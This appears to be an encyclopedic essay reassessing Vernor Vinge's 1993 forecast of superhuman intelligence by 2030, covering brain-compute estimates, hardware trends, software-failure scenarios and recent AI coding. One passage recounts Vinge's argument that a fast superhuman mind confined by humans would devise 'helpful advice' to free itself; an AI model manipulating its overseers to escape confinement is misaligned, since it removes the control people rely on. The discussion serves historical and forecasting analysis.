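# Vernor Vinge's forecast of superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, reassessed in the 2020s

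## What Vinge forecast in 1993

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He used the term "technological Singularity" for the change he expected once technology produced such intelligence, and argued that nobody could use existing models to predict human affairs after that change. Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician and science fiction novelist who taught at San Diego State University and won several Hugo Awards.

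Vinge had raised the idea in an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he describes it as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The 1993 essay was a talk for VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March 1993. According to the foreword of the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the organisers wanted a place for speculative, far-term ideas and chose keynote speakers who had contributed to two different fields. The keynote speakers included Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose estimate of when computers would match the brain's processing power Vinge cites in the essay.

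Later that year Vinge revised the text for the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*. The revision, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), kept the argument and the dates but cut some asides and qualifications. In the NASA version he had written that three of his routes to superhuman intelligence depend "in large part" on better computer hardware, and that his forecast rested "largely" on the hardware trend. The magazine version omits both hedges, as well as the abstract, which contains the essay's most quoted lines. Vinge (2013), also titled *Technological Singularity*, reprinted the magazine text in an anthology with notes he had added in 2003, again without the abstract. The forecast therefore differs somewhat between the NASA and magazine versions.

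### The Singularity and the intelligence explosion

Vinge defined the Singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The mathematician Stan Ulam recalled in 1958 that John von Neumann had already used the word, speaking of technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the Singularity, and wrote that without it people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

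Vinge supported the idea of so sharp a break with an analogy. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection does. Vinge thought a mind that ran such trials at much higher speeds would differ from humans as radically as humans differ from other animals. The analogy illustrates his claim, but it is not evidence that the next step would be as large as the last one.

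Vinge took the mechanism from the British statistician I. J. Good, whom he quoted at length. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than any human could. Its successor could do better still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it would probably be built in the twentieth century, but it was not. Vinge accepted the mechanism but wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

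Vinge calls the process a runaway and claims that each round of improvement takes less time than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the first superhuman machine needs two years to design its successor and that each later generation needs half as long as its predecessor. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, never exceeds four years, however many generations follow. But if improvements become harder to find as fast as the designers get better at finding them, every generation takes two years and progress is steady. Vinge does not argue against this second case. He writes only that "there seems no reason" why greater minds should not go on to build greater ones still, and faster each time.

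### Four routes and two kinds of superhumanity

Vinge lists four ways to reach greater-than-human intelligence. Engineers may build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up" as one superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers may become so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists may find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

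Vinge called the network and interface routes intelligence amplification (IA), which means using computers to raise human ability instead of building a separate machine mind. He thought IA was very likely a much easier road than pure AI, reasoning that evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in people. Checking his forecast therefore means looking at IA as well as at whether a machine has become superhuman.

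He also distinguishes two meanings of "superhuman". The first, weak superhumanity, is a human-level mind running much faster. Vinge argues that nobody could safely confine such a mind. If you were locked in your house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, he says, then over some years of your own time you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. At that ratio, five years of your thinking would take less than three minutes of the masters' time. Vinge guesses that a weakly superhuman entity would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but at the same ratio even three weeks would give it more than fifty thousand years of thinking.

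Vinge was much vaguer about strong superhumanity, a mind of a higher kind, than about the weak kind. He illustrated the difference by imagining a dog's mind run at very high speed and asking whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He believed that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to what the world would be like after superintelligence arrived.

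Speakers at the symposium already disagreed about whether speed alone makes a mind smarter. In the panel discussion NASA transcribed, Moravec said that machines like humans but faster would be smarter, since they could tackle problems that people cannot. The moderator, Geoffrey Landis, objected that Einstein's discovery of relativity would have been impressive even if it had taken him fifty years. In 1993 Vinge counted a faster mind as a form of superintelligence, which he called "weak superhumanity."

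### Two dated claims

The essay contains two dated claims, one in the abstract and one in the body, and they are not about the same thing.

| | Abstract | Body |
|---|---|---|
| What Vinge dates | having "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" | "the creation of greater than human intelligence" |
| Latest date | within thirty years, so March 2023 | during the next thirty years; a surprise if after 2030 |
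| Earliest date | none | a surprise if before 2005 |
| What follows | the human era ends "shortly after" | progress runs away on ever shorter time scales |
| Printings | NASA proceedings, Vinge's own web copy | these, the magazine and the 2013 reprint |

Vinge gives the range of 2005 to 2030 in a parenthesis, in response to the writer Charles Platt, who had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for the last thirty years. (The essay cites this as a private communication, so the only account of it is Vinge's one sentence.) Platt's complaint has force because someone can forecast an event "within thirty years" in 1963, again in 1993 and again in 2023 without ever meeting a deadline. Vinge gave calendar years because he did not want to be "guilty of a relative-time ambiguity".

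Thirty years from 1993 is 2023, but Vinge's range extends to 2030. He seems to have expected superhuman intelligence by about 2023 and allowed seven more years before he would be surprised. A remark elsewhere in the essay suggests that he privately expected it sooner. He writes that he would be more comfortable regarding these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty", which would put them around 2013. The remark is more a joke than an estimate, but 2013 is within his range.

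Later retellings tend to merge the two claims. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*, an entry in an online timeline, puts the range directly after the sentences from the abstract, as if Vinge were refining one estimate. A press passage in ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* reduces the forecast to computers becoming so powerful by 2030 that a new superintelligence would emerge. It omits the year 2005, the hedge about surprise and the biological route.

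### Having the means, creating the mind, ending the era

Much of the disagreement over whether Vinge was right comes from treating three events as one: gaining the means to create a superhuman intelligence, creating one, and the end of the human era.

Whether people had the means to create superhuman intelligence by March 2023 depends on what counts as the means. If raw computing power is enough, a defender of Vinge can argue from estimates of the brain's processing power. If the means include knowing how to turn that power into a mind, the only sure proof is to build one. If somebody created a superhuman intelligence in 2028 with the computers and methods of 2022, Vinge's defenders could fairly say that the means had existed on time. For now the claim is unproven, and it is hard to see what could refute it except proof that some necessary ingredient was missing in 2023.

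The creation of such an intelligence is a clearer test. Vinge wrote that he believed it would occur during the next thirty years, but it had not occurred by March 2023. His wider range does not end until the end of 2030. One difficulty is that he thought the event that set it off would probably surprise even the researchers, who might think that they were "just tweaking some parameters". Asked on the NASA panel how an intelligent being could design something more intelligent than itself, he answered that the word "design" might have to be weakened. Developers would use tools to generate partial solutions, keep what worked, and end up with a creature that they did not understand.

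The end of the human era is the most dramatic of the three and has the least definite date. Taken literally, the abstract places it shortly after people have the means to create superhuman intelligence, without mentioning anyone using them. On that reading, the era should have ended not long after 2023, and it has not. The body of the essay instead dates it from the arrival of the Singularity, with the Post-Human era beginning "a month or two (or a day or two)" later. This version can't be tested until a superhuman intelligence exists. People could also survive the end of the era as Vinge describes it, much as other animals have survived the rise of humans. He calls physical extinction "one possibility" and writes elsewhere of humankind passing from centre stage.

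### What "I'll be surprised" commits him to

"I'll be surprised" expresses confidence without giving a number, which makes Vinge's forecast hard to judge. If he put the chance of superhuman intelligence arriving between 2005 and 2030 at 80 per cent and 2030 passes without it, he made a reasonable forecast that happened to fail, as one in five such forecasts should. If he meant 99 per cent, he was badly overconfident. The outcome alone won't show which he meant, and any percentage a reader supplies for him is a guess.

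Vinge says that he will be surprised if the event occurs before 2005 or after 2030. Strictly, this wording also leaves out the possibility that it never occurs, which he took seriously. His section on whether the Singularity can be avoided opens, "Well, maybe it won't happen at all". He mentions the arguments of the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle against the practicality of machine minds. He also mentions the possibility that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the hardware of 1993 was far behind the brain.

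This seems to conflict with other passages, where he calls the creation of superhuman intelligence "imminent" and the coming of the Singularity an "inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness. But he is unsure only whether such a mind can be built. If it can, he is certain that no law or treaty will prevent it, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, and forbidding such advances only ensures that somebody else makes them first. He writes, "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will". The range is therefore best read as conditional on superhuman intelligence being possible, and he believes fairly strongly that it is.

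This does not completely rescue the forecast, because Vinge also wrote, without any condition, that he believed greater-than-human intelligence would be created. If none exists when 2031 begins, he will have been wrong, whether the event is late or impossible.

### What would count as the forecast coming true

The forecast comes true if people create a greater-than-human intelligence by any of the four routes between the start of 2005 and the end of 2030. "This event", in the sentence about surprise, means that act of creation. The runaway is a further prediction, although Vinge blurs the distinction somewhat by calling superhumanity the essence of the Singularity in one passage and the intellectual runaway its essence in another. If a superhuman mind appeared in 2029 and progress then failed to accelerate, he would be right about the date but wrong about the consequences.

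Vinge did not specify in 1993 how much greater than human an intelligence had to be, or at what. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he spoke of creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", a much stricter standard than "greater than human". That standard fits his 1993 essay, where he noted that chess programs could already beat almost all humans and that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. He treated neither as the arrival of superhuman intelligence, so superhuman skill in one field is not enough, and neither are record test scores.

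Hardware parity, when a computer matches the estimated raw processing power of a human brain, does not count either. Vinge expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought self-aware machines would come only after hardware had gone well past the brain. A human-level mind running thousands of times faster is the borderline case. It would meet his 1993 wording as weak superhumanity, but someone using his 2007 wording could object that a faster mind is not necessarily more creative than a human one.

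Vinge's forecast requires greater-than-human intelligence, although the word "awake" might seem to require that the machine be conscious too. He puts the word in quotation marks and offers no way to check whether a machine is awake. The interface and biological routes would start from people, who are already conscious, so consciousness cannot mark the event there.

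## When computers reached the estimated power of the brain

Vinge never set out step by step how he got from the hardware trend to his dates, but the reasoning amounts to three premises:

1. Computer hardware has improved steadily for decades and will keep improving.
2. Within a few decades, computers will reach hardware parity with the human brain.
3. Some time after parity, people will create machines with greater-than-human intelligence.

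Vinge relied on Moravec for the first two premises. Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) plotted the falling cost of computing and extended the curve. Vinge gave less support for the third premise. He thought it was probably foolish to expect a human-level machine before the hardware was as powerful as a brain, but this makes hardware that powerful a requirement without showing that a mind will follow. He added that if people can build a human equivalent, there is "little doubt" that they can soon build something more intelligent.

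Vinge expected trouble with the software, which would delay superhuman intelligence beyond the point when computers matched the estimated power of the brain. He never estimated the length of this delay, but his 2005–2030 window has to allow for it.

### The 1992 workshop

When Vinge wrote the essay, researchers disagreed widely about how much computing a brain does. Citing a personal communication from Kurt Thearling, he describes an August 1992 workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", held by Thinking Machines Corporation, an American supercomputer maker. Few participants doubted that machines could think. They generally agreed that minds can exist on something other than biological tissue and that algorithms are central to a mind.

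Vinge reports that they disagreed about the raw power of the brain. The majority accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware parity was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032. An optimistic minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were at most a thousand times slower than the brain. A pessimistic minority thought they might be as much as ten billion times slower, because of the computing that goes on inside single neurons. The pessimists pointed to work such as a 1991 model by S. Rasmussen and colleagues, in which the protein scaffolding inside a neuron also computes.

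Such estimates are usually compared in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is a calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993* lists a Thinking Machines CM-5 at Los Alamos as the fastest supercomputer in the first TOP500 ranking. It reached 59.7 billion FLOP/s on Linpack, a test in which computers solve large sets of linear equations. TOP500's *CM-5/1024* gives its theoretical peak as 131 billion. The fastest computer running in 1992 managed about 20 billion, so 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s is a fair figure for the period, give or take a factor of three. Using that figure, the optimists put the brain at no more than 6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and the pessimists put it as high as 6 × 10²⁰.

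The majority's position is harder to convert into a computing speed because it is a date. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that *Mind Children* put the brain at ten trillion (10¹³) operations per second. That is about 170 times the speed of the CM-5, well within three orders of magnitude. The majority and the optimists therefore seem to have roughly agreed about the brain's computing power.

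The long range of dates may come from different assumptions about the price of the computer. Moravec expected a $10,000 machine to reach 10¹³ by about 2020 or 2030, which is 28 to 38 years after the workshop, while a supercomputer would get there much sooner. Vinge doesn't say which kind of computer the participants had in mind. A supercomputer was due to reach parity at about the time his forecast window opened, but a cheap machine was due to reach it near the end of the window, with little or no time left for the software lag.

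### Estimating the brain's power

Moravec's later estimate, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), is based on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eyeball, because researchers understood it well and had written robot vision programs that do a similar job. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each indicating an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and updates them about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

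This was Moravec's third estimate. In the early 1970s he had counted switching operations in the brain and got 10¹². For *Mind Children* he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He then scaled up from the retina by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

An estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second allows only 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec concedes that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His estimate is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. This is the main point on which he and the pessimists at the workshop disagree. If a mind depends on the details of what happens inside each neuron, such programs can't reproduce it and the estimate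 is far too low.

Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves with about 1/30 of the computing power Moravec estimated for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and concluded that the match supported his estimate. But he had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency, so he could have fit a brain estimate ten times as high by assuming an efficiency of 1/300.

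A fuller investigation came from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods:

- working out what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do its tasks;
- scaling up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, as Moravec did;
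- using the brain's energy budget and the laws of physics to set an upper bound;
- using the amount of communication within the brain as evidence of its computing capacity.

Carlsmith relied most on estimating the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms, which gave a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough to match the brain at its tasks, and less than 10 per cent likely that more than 10²¹ is needed. He warned that the science was far from settled and that his choice of experts may have favoured low estimates. The workshop's majority figure of 10¹³ is at the bottom of his plausible range, and the pessimists' figure of 6 × 10²⁰ is thousands of times the top.

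### When the machines got there

The table compares these estimates with the speed of the fastest general-purpose supercomputers on Linpack. It counts each of Moravec's instructions as one FLOP, which is accurate enough for a comparison spanning eight orders of magnitude.

| Estimate of the brain's power | FLOP/s | When the fastest machine reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 (workshop majority) | 10¹³ | 2002 |
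| Workshop optimists, 1992 | up to 6 × 10¹³ | 2004 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 2005 |
| Carlsmith, 2020, "more likely than not" enough | 10¹⁵ | 2008 |
| Carlsmith, 2020, top of the plausible range | 10¹⁷ | 2018 |
| Workshop pessimists, 1992 | up to 6 × 10²⁰ | no supercomputer; AI data centres from about 2026 |

A speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is one petaflop. The Japanese institute RIKEN reached it first, in June 2006, with MDGRAPE-3, a special-purpose machine that could not run Linpack. IBM's Roadrunner at Los Alamos became the first general-purpose computer to sustain a petaflop in May 2008. In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) wrote that "we are into petaflops computing" and that we still seemed to be on track with the hardware side of Moravec's picture.

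Cheap hardware took longer. In 1998 Moravec predicted that a machine costing about $1,000 would reach 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 2020s. Grace (2015), writing for the research project AI Impacts, found prices of about $3 per billion FLOP/s, fairly consistent with his graph. At that price, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would have cost $300,000. According to Carlsmith, Nvidia's V100 chip offered about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for roughly $10,000 by 2020. That is still ten times Moravec's target price, but it exceeds his older goal of 10¹³ for $10,000. A single Nvidia H100, released in 2022, has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI work, which matches Carlsmith's central figure.

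Matching the pessimists' figure takes about 600,000 H100s. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, measures data centres in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match their total computing power. It put the largest AI data centre at 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and found that the record had doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace held, the record passed 600,000 in early 2026. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports, from Epoch AI's data, that the two biggest sites, Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, together had 2.1 million by November 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists Colossus 2 as the largest by computing capacity, so it must have at least half of that total, or about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

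This does not prove that any computer has matched the brain, even on the pessimists' estimate of its power. The CM-5's speed was for 64-bit arithmetic. An H100 is more than ten times slower at this than at 16-bit arithmetic, and on the 64-bit measure Colossus 2 still falls short of 6 × 10²⁰. AI programs can use lower precision, so the 16-bit figure is probably fairer. Much of the brain's supposed advantage could also lie in memory or in moving data, which a count of operations leaves out. Carlsmith gives the same warning about his own estimates.

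### Running a mind and training one

Hardware parity means that a computer has as much computing power as a brain that already knows how to think. The computer also needs software. Modern AI systems get theirs through training, in which the system adjusts itself over a huge number of examples. Training takes far more computing than running the finished system. Carlsmith mentions an image-recognition program that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

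It might therefore be fairer to compare the training of an AI model with the years a person spends growing up and learning. Thirty years is about 950 million seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ operations in that time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in 2025. By these estimates, training GPT-4 took about twenty times as many operations as a brain performs in thirty years, and training Grok 4 took about five hundred times as many.

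The comparison is loose, mainly because nobody knows the brain's true computing power. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, a brain performs 10²² operations in thirty years, and GPT-4's training used two thousand times as many. At the high end, a brain performs 10²⁶, and GPT-4's training used only a fifth as many. The two also learn differently. A child starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which these totals leave out. The child also uses much of its brain's computing to see, move and keep its body alive, while a language model learns largely from more text than anyone could read. A model that used more operations than a person therefore did not necessarily learn more, and may have used them less efficiently.

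The example is more useful for showing why superhuman intelligence did not appear in 2008. Roadrunner had roughly the power of a brain on Carlsmith's central estimate, but at one petaflop it would have needed more than 600 years to train GPT-4. At its peak speed of about 10²¹ FLOP/s, Colossus 2 could in theory do it in six hours, although real training runs reach only part of peak speed.

Moravec had partly foreseen this. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998), he imagined big computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the machine inside a robot, that would do the learning once and give every robot a copy. He did not apply this idea to his forecast dates, which are for machines powerful enough to run a mind.

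### How well the argument held up

The second premise held up well. Every estimate of the brain's power from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second implies that the largest machines matched it between 2002 and 2018, within the majority's range of 2002 to 2032. Even if the pessimists were right, parity may have come in 2026. The premise could still be wrong if the brain does something that operations per second can't measure, and faster machines would not settle whether it does.

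The record of the first premise is a little more mixed. Vinge wrote that if the pessimists were right, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work. Instead, the speed of the fastest supercomputer doubled about every 13 months from 1993 to 2008 and about every 17 months from 2008 to 2022. It has doubled only once since, to 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for China's LineShine, and Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that the November 2026 list had fewer new machines than any before it. But this slowdown has a different cause from the one Vinge described. AI companies are buying up the best chips, and their data centres have grown much faster than supercomputers ever did.

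The third premise is the weakest, and Vinge's qualification about software makes it hard to test. Capable language models arrived about fifteen years after the first petaflop supercomputer, on machines far more powerful than most estimates of the brain's computing power. This fits his expectation of a lag, but so would a lag of five years or fifty, because he never said how long it should be. He was also only partly right in attributing the lag to false starts and experimentation. There were plenty of those, but developers also had to wait for enough computing power to train large models, so part of the apparent software delay was a hardware delay.

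AI researchers were already arguing in the 1970s about whether hardware caused the progress in AI or only made it possible. Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec disagreed, and in *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) he blamed AI's slow progress on what he called the long stall. From 1960 to 1990 computing got cheaper, but research budgets shrank just as fast, and AI programs kept running at about a million instructions per second. In the 1990s the speed rose more than a hundredfold, and programs started to read text and recognise speech.

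The timing supports Moravec, but better methods arrived along with faster computers, so it doesn't show how much of the progress came from each. His account of text recognition suggests that the two were connected. At ten million instructions per second, programs recognised letters using hand-designed parts. Past a hundred million, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Faster hardware had made learning practical, and learning then gave programmers a way to turn more hardware into better software. Carlsmith similarly says that training turns computing power and data into software that people wouldn't otherwise know how to write.

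Roadrunner is the main evidence on the other side. By a reasonable estimate it matched the brain's computing power, but the US government used it to model the decay of nuclear weapons, and it did not produce a mind. Moravec had predicted this, since he doubted that anyone would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one human when millions of real ones were available. Vinge allowed that a computer weaker than the brain might still run a mind slowly. If the brain does 10¹⁵ operations per second, and ignoring memory limits, the CM-5 would have needed between four and five hours for each second of thought. He called this far-fetched, and nobody in 1993 knew how to write such a program.

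Powerful hardware was necessary, but it caused progress only once people had a method that improves with more computing. Vinge's trend gave a good estimate of when the hardware would arrive, but no reason to expect such a method by 2030. He had to assume that someone would find one within the 25 years his forecast allowed. He later gave the half-serious name "Murphy's Counterpoint" to the possibility that software would gain very little from faster machines.

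## The argument that software would fail, and how it fared

Vinge changed his mind between 1993 and 2003 about what was most likely to prevent the Singularity. In his 1993 essay, the danger was that hardware would level off too soon because engineers could not automate chip design. In notes he added in 2003, he wrote that this account misses the strongest argument against the Singularity, which is that people might build computers with enough raw power but be unable to organise the parts into something that behaves in a superhuman way. In that scenario, programmers would attempt larger and larger projects and fail, and they would never master the biological methods that might let them teach or grow a machine instead of programming it line by line.

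Computers reached most estimates of the brain's computing power between 2002 and 2018, which counts against the 1993 version of the argument. The later version is harder to answer, because reaching that power doesn't settle whether anyone can make software that uses it well.

### Legacy Software Forever and the Age of Failed Dreams

Vinge developed the idea in talks to technical audiences. In notes for the April 2005 USENIX computing conference, Vinge (2005) told his listeners not to believe a trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", although his own forecast rested largely on one. He instead offered four scenarios, three of which were based on possible futures for Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In one scenario computing collapses, and in another growth continues long enough to produce humanity's successors.

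In the remaining hardware scenario, "Legacy Software Forever", growth levels off, either because hardware designers run out of ideas or because programmers can't manage complexity beyond some limit. Programmers then spend their careers choosing between "software archeology" and reinventing the wheel. Vinge had already used this future in his novel *A Deepness in the Sky*, set thousands of years after hardware and software stop improving.

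By the 2007 talk, Vinge had turned the scenario into a chain of events. Software projects meant to exploit faster computers fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can disguise the failures and their sponsors give up. Customers have less reason to buy better hardware, so manufacturers improve it more slowly, although no physical barrier prevents faster progress. Research in materials science suffers because it depends on new generations of computers. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage keeps improving the longest, which leaves people with excellent entertainment and enormous databases that no software can properly exploit. Strong AI never arrives, and most people are not surprised. Vinge called the early years of this future the Age of Failed Dreams. He pictured elderly enthusiasts in 2040, ten years after his window closes, asking where the Singularity is.

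In notes for a September 2005 conference, Vinge (2005) summed up the possibility that software would fail as Murphy's Law trumping Moore's Law, but he still called the Singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

Vinge also used Edelson's Law, which he credited to Steve Edelson. In the April 2005 version, if knowledge grows exponentially, so does the number of inventions that people could make but don't. The 2007 version replaces inventions with important insights. Vinge was inconsistent about what the law showed. In 2005 he listed it as a symptom of stagnation, but in 2007 he attributed it to progress too fast for human minds to follow, and suggested that a slowdown would give people time to catch up. It is a poor symptom in either case, because nobody can count missed inventions or insights.

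### Murphy's Counterpoint as a formula

The 2003 notes contain what Vinge called a "semi-whimsical" counterpoint to Moore's Law. The maximum possible effectiveness of a software system rises "in direct proportion to the log" of the effectiveness of the hardware, by which he meant its speed, bandwidth and memory capacity. If E is the effectiveness of the best possible software, H is the effectiveness of the hardware and k is a constant, then:

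E = k × log H

The logarithm of H grows by the same amount each time H doubles. For example, suppose that k = 1, the logarithm is base 2, and hardware starts at 1,024 (2¹⁰) units, so E starts at 10. Suppose also that hardware doubles every two years.

| Years | Hardware, relative to the start | Software effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 32 | 15 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 20 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 25 |

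After thirty years the hardware is 32,768 times as powerful and the software is two and a half times as effective. The first doubling of hardware power makes software 10 per cent more effective, and the fifteenth only about 4 per cent.

The figures 10 and 25 depend on the choice of units. If the units of hardware were 1,024 times smaller, E would run from 20 to 35 and would less than double. But each doubling of hardware adds the same amount to E in any units, and evidence can test that claim. Because the formula gives the "maximum possible" E, a slow, badly written program doesn't confirm it, since somebody might write a better one for the same machine. A single kind of software that improved much faster than the logarithm would refute it.

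The formula also explains why hardware might level off. Suppose that each doubling of a chip's transistors doubles the design work, while the design software improves as in the table. After five doublings there is 32 times as much work and the tools are 1.5 times as effective, so the manufacturer needs about 21 times as many designers. Within a few more doublings it can't hire enough. In the 1993 essay, hardware levels off because engineers can't automate chip design, and the Counterpoint would be one reason why they can't.

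Vinge offered no data for the Counterpoint, but others had made similar complaints. In Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier claimed to see a "reverse Moore's Law", in which software gets slower and more bloated as processors get faster, until it uses up the gains. He admitted this was not entirely fair, since speech recognition and machine translation had improved.

A more specific worry arose in the mid-2000s, when chip makers struggled to make single processors much faster and began putting several on each chip. Crooked Timber's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), a blog post, took this as an early sign that Moore's Law was slowing. It added that programs for such chips are harder to write and that some tasks are hard to divide among processors. If a tenth of a program's work has to happen in sequence, even a million processors can't make the program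 ten times as fast.

There is also a general reason to expect logarithmic returns, unrelated to computers. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that they are typical of any area with many disparate problems, at least over a reasonable range of resources. Suppose that a field has ten problems that take a day each, ten that take ten days and ten that take a hundred. People who start with the easiest solve ten problems in 10 days of work, twenty in 110 and thirty in 1,110. Each set of ten takes ten times as much work as the one before. Many AI benchmarks are also collections of unrelated questions of varying difficulty, so scores on them may rise with the logarithm of resources for the same reason.

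### The symptoms and the record

Vinge's argument is easier to check against his list of symptoms than against the formula. The symptom he described was that failures of large software projects would become worse as hardware improved. Such projects have failed, and their sponsors have sometimes given up on them. The FBI abandoned its Virtual Case File in 2005 after spending more than $100 million, and the British government began to dismantle the health service's national IT programme in 2011 after spending billions of pounds. But both were mainly record-keeping systems that did not need exceptional hardware, and a few famous cases can't show a trend.

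He also expected spectacular failures in large attempts at total automation. His example was a fully automatic air traffic system that brings a dozen aircraft to the same point, but human controllers still direct aircraft, so his example is untested. The closest real case may be the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and grounded flights in several countries. Vinge was right that one bug can do damage in many places at once, but the rest of the sequence he described did not happen.

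The argument depends on falling demand for advanced hardware. In Vinge's scenario, manufacturers slow down because nobody can properly exploit their products. Demand has risen instead, and AI companies are buying up the best chips because their software improves when it gets more of them.

The first symptom on the 2007 list, that software creation would remain "the province of software engineering", has a more mixed record. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and the share of code doesn't show who decided what to build or how valuable the code was.

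One project shows the change more clearly. Bun is a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. But Bun had grown to 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite it, with no time for new features or bug fixes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did it in 11 days in May 2026 using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

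Sumner first spent about three hours with the model working out how to translate each Zig pattern into Rust, and the model wrote up the results as a guide. Instances of the model then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He tried the procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, some instances were undoing the work of others, so he changed their instructions and restarted them. Eventually 64 instances worked in parallel, producing up to 1,300 lines a minute.

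Two more instances reviewed each piece of code without seeing the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught, for example, a bug that would have freed the same memory twice, even though the code had compiled without errors. None of the translated program worked at first. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, clearing about 1,600 compiler errors took roughly 12 hours. The model then worked through Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks and did not depend on the language Bun was written in.

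Sumner reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version of Bun since 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed". He is not neutral, since he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number higher than the latest public release. This supports the claim that Anthropic shipped the new version, but it doesn't show how reliable that version is.

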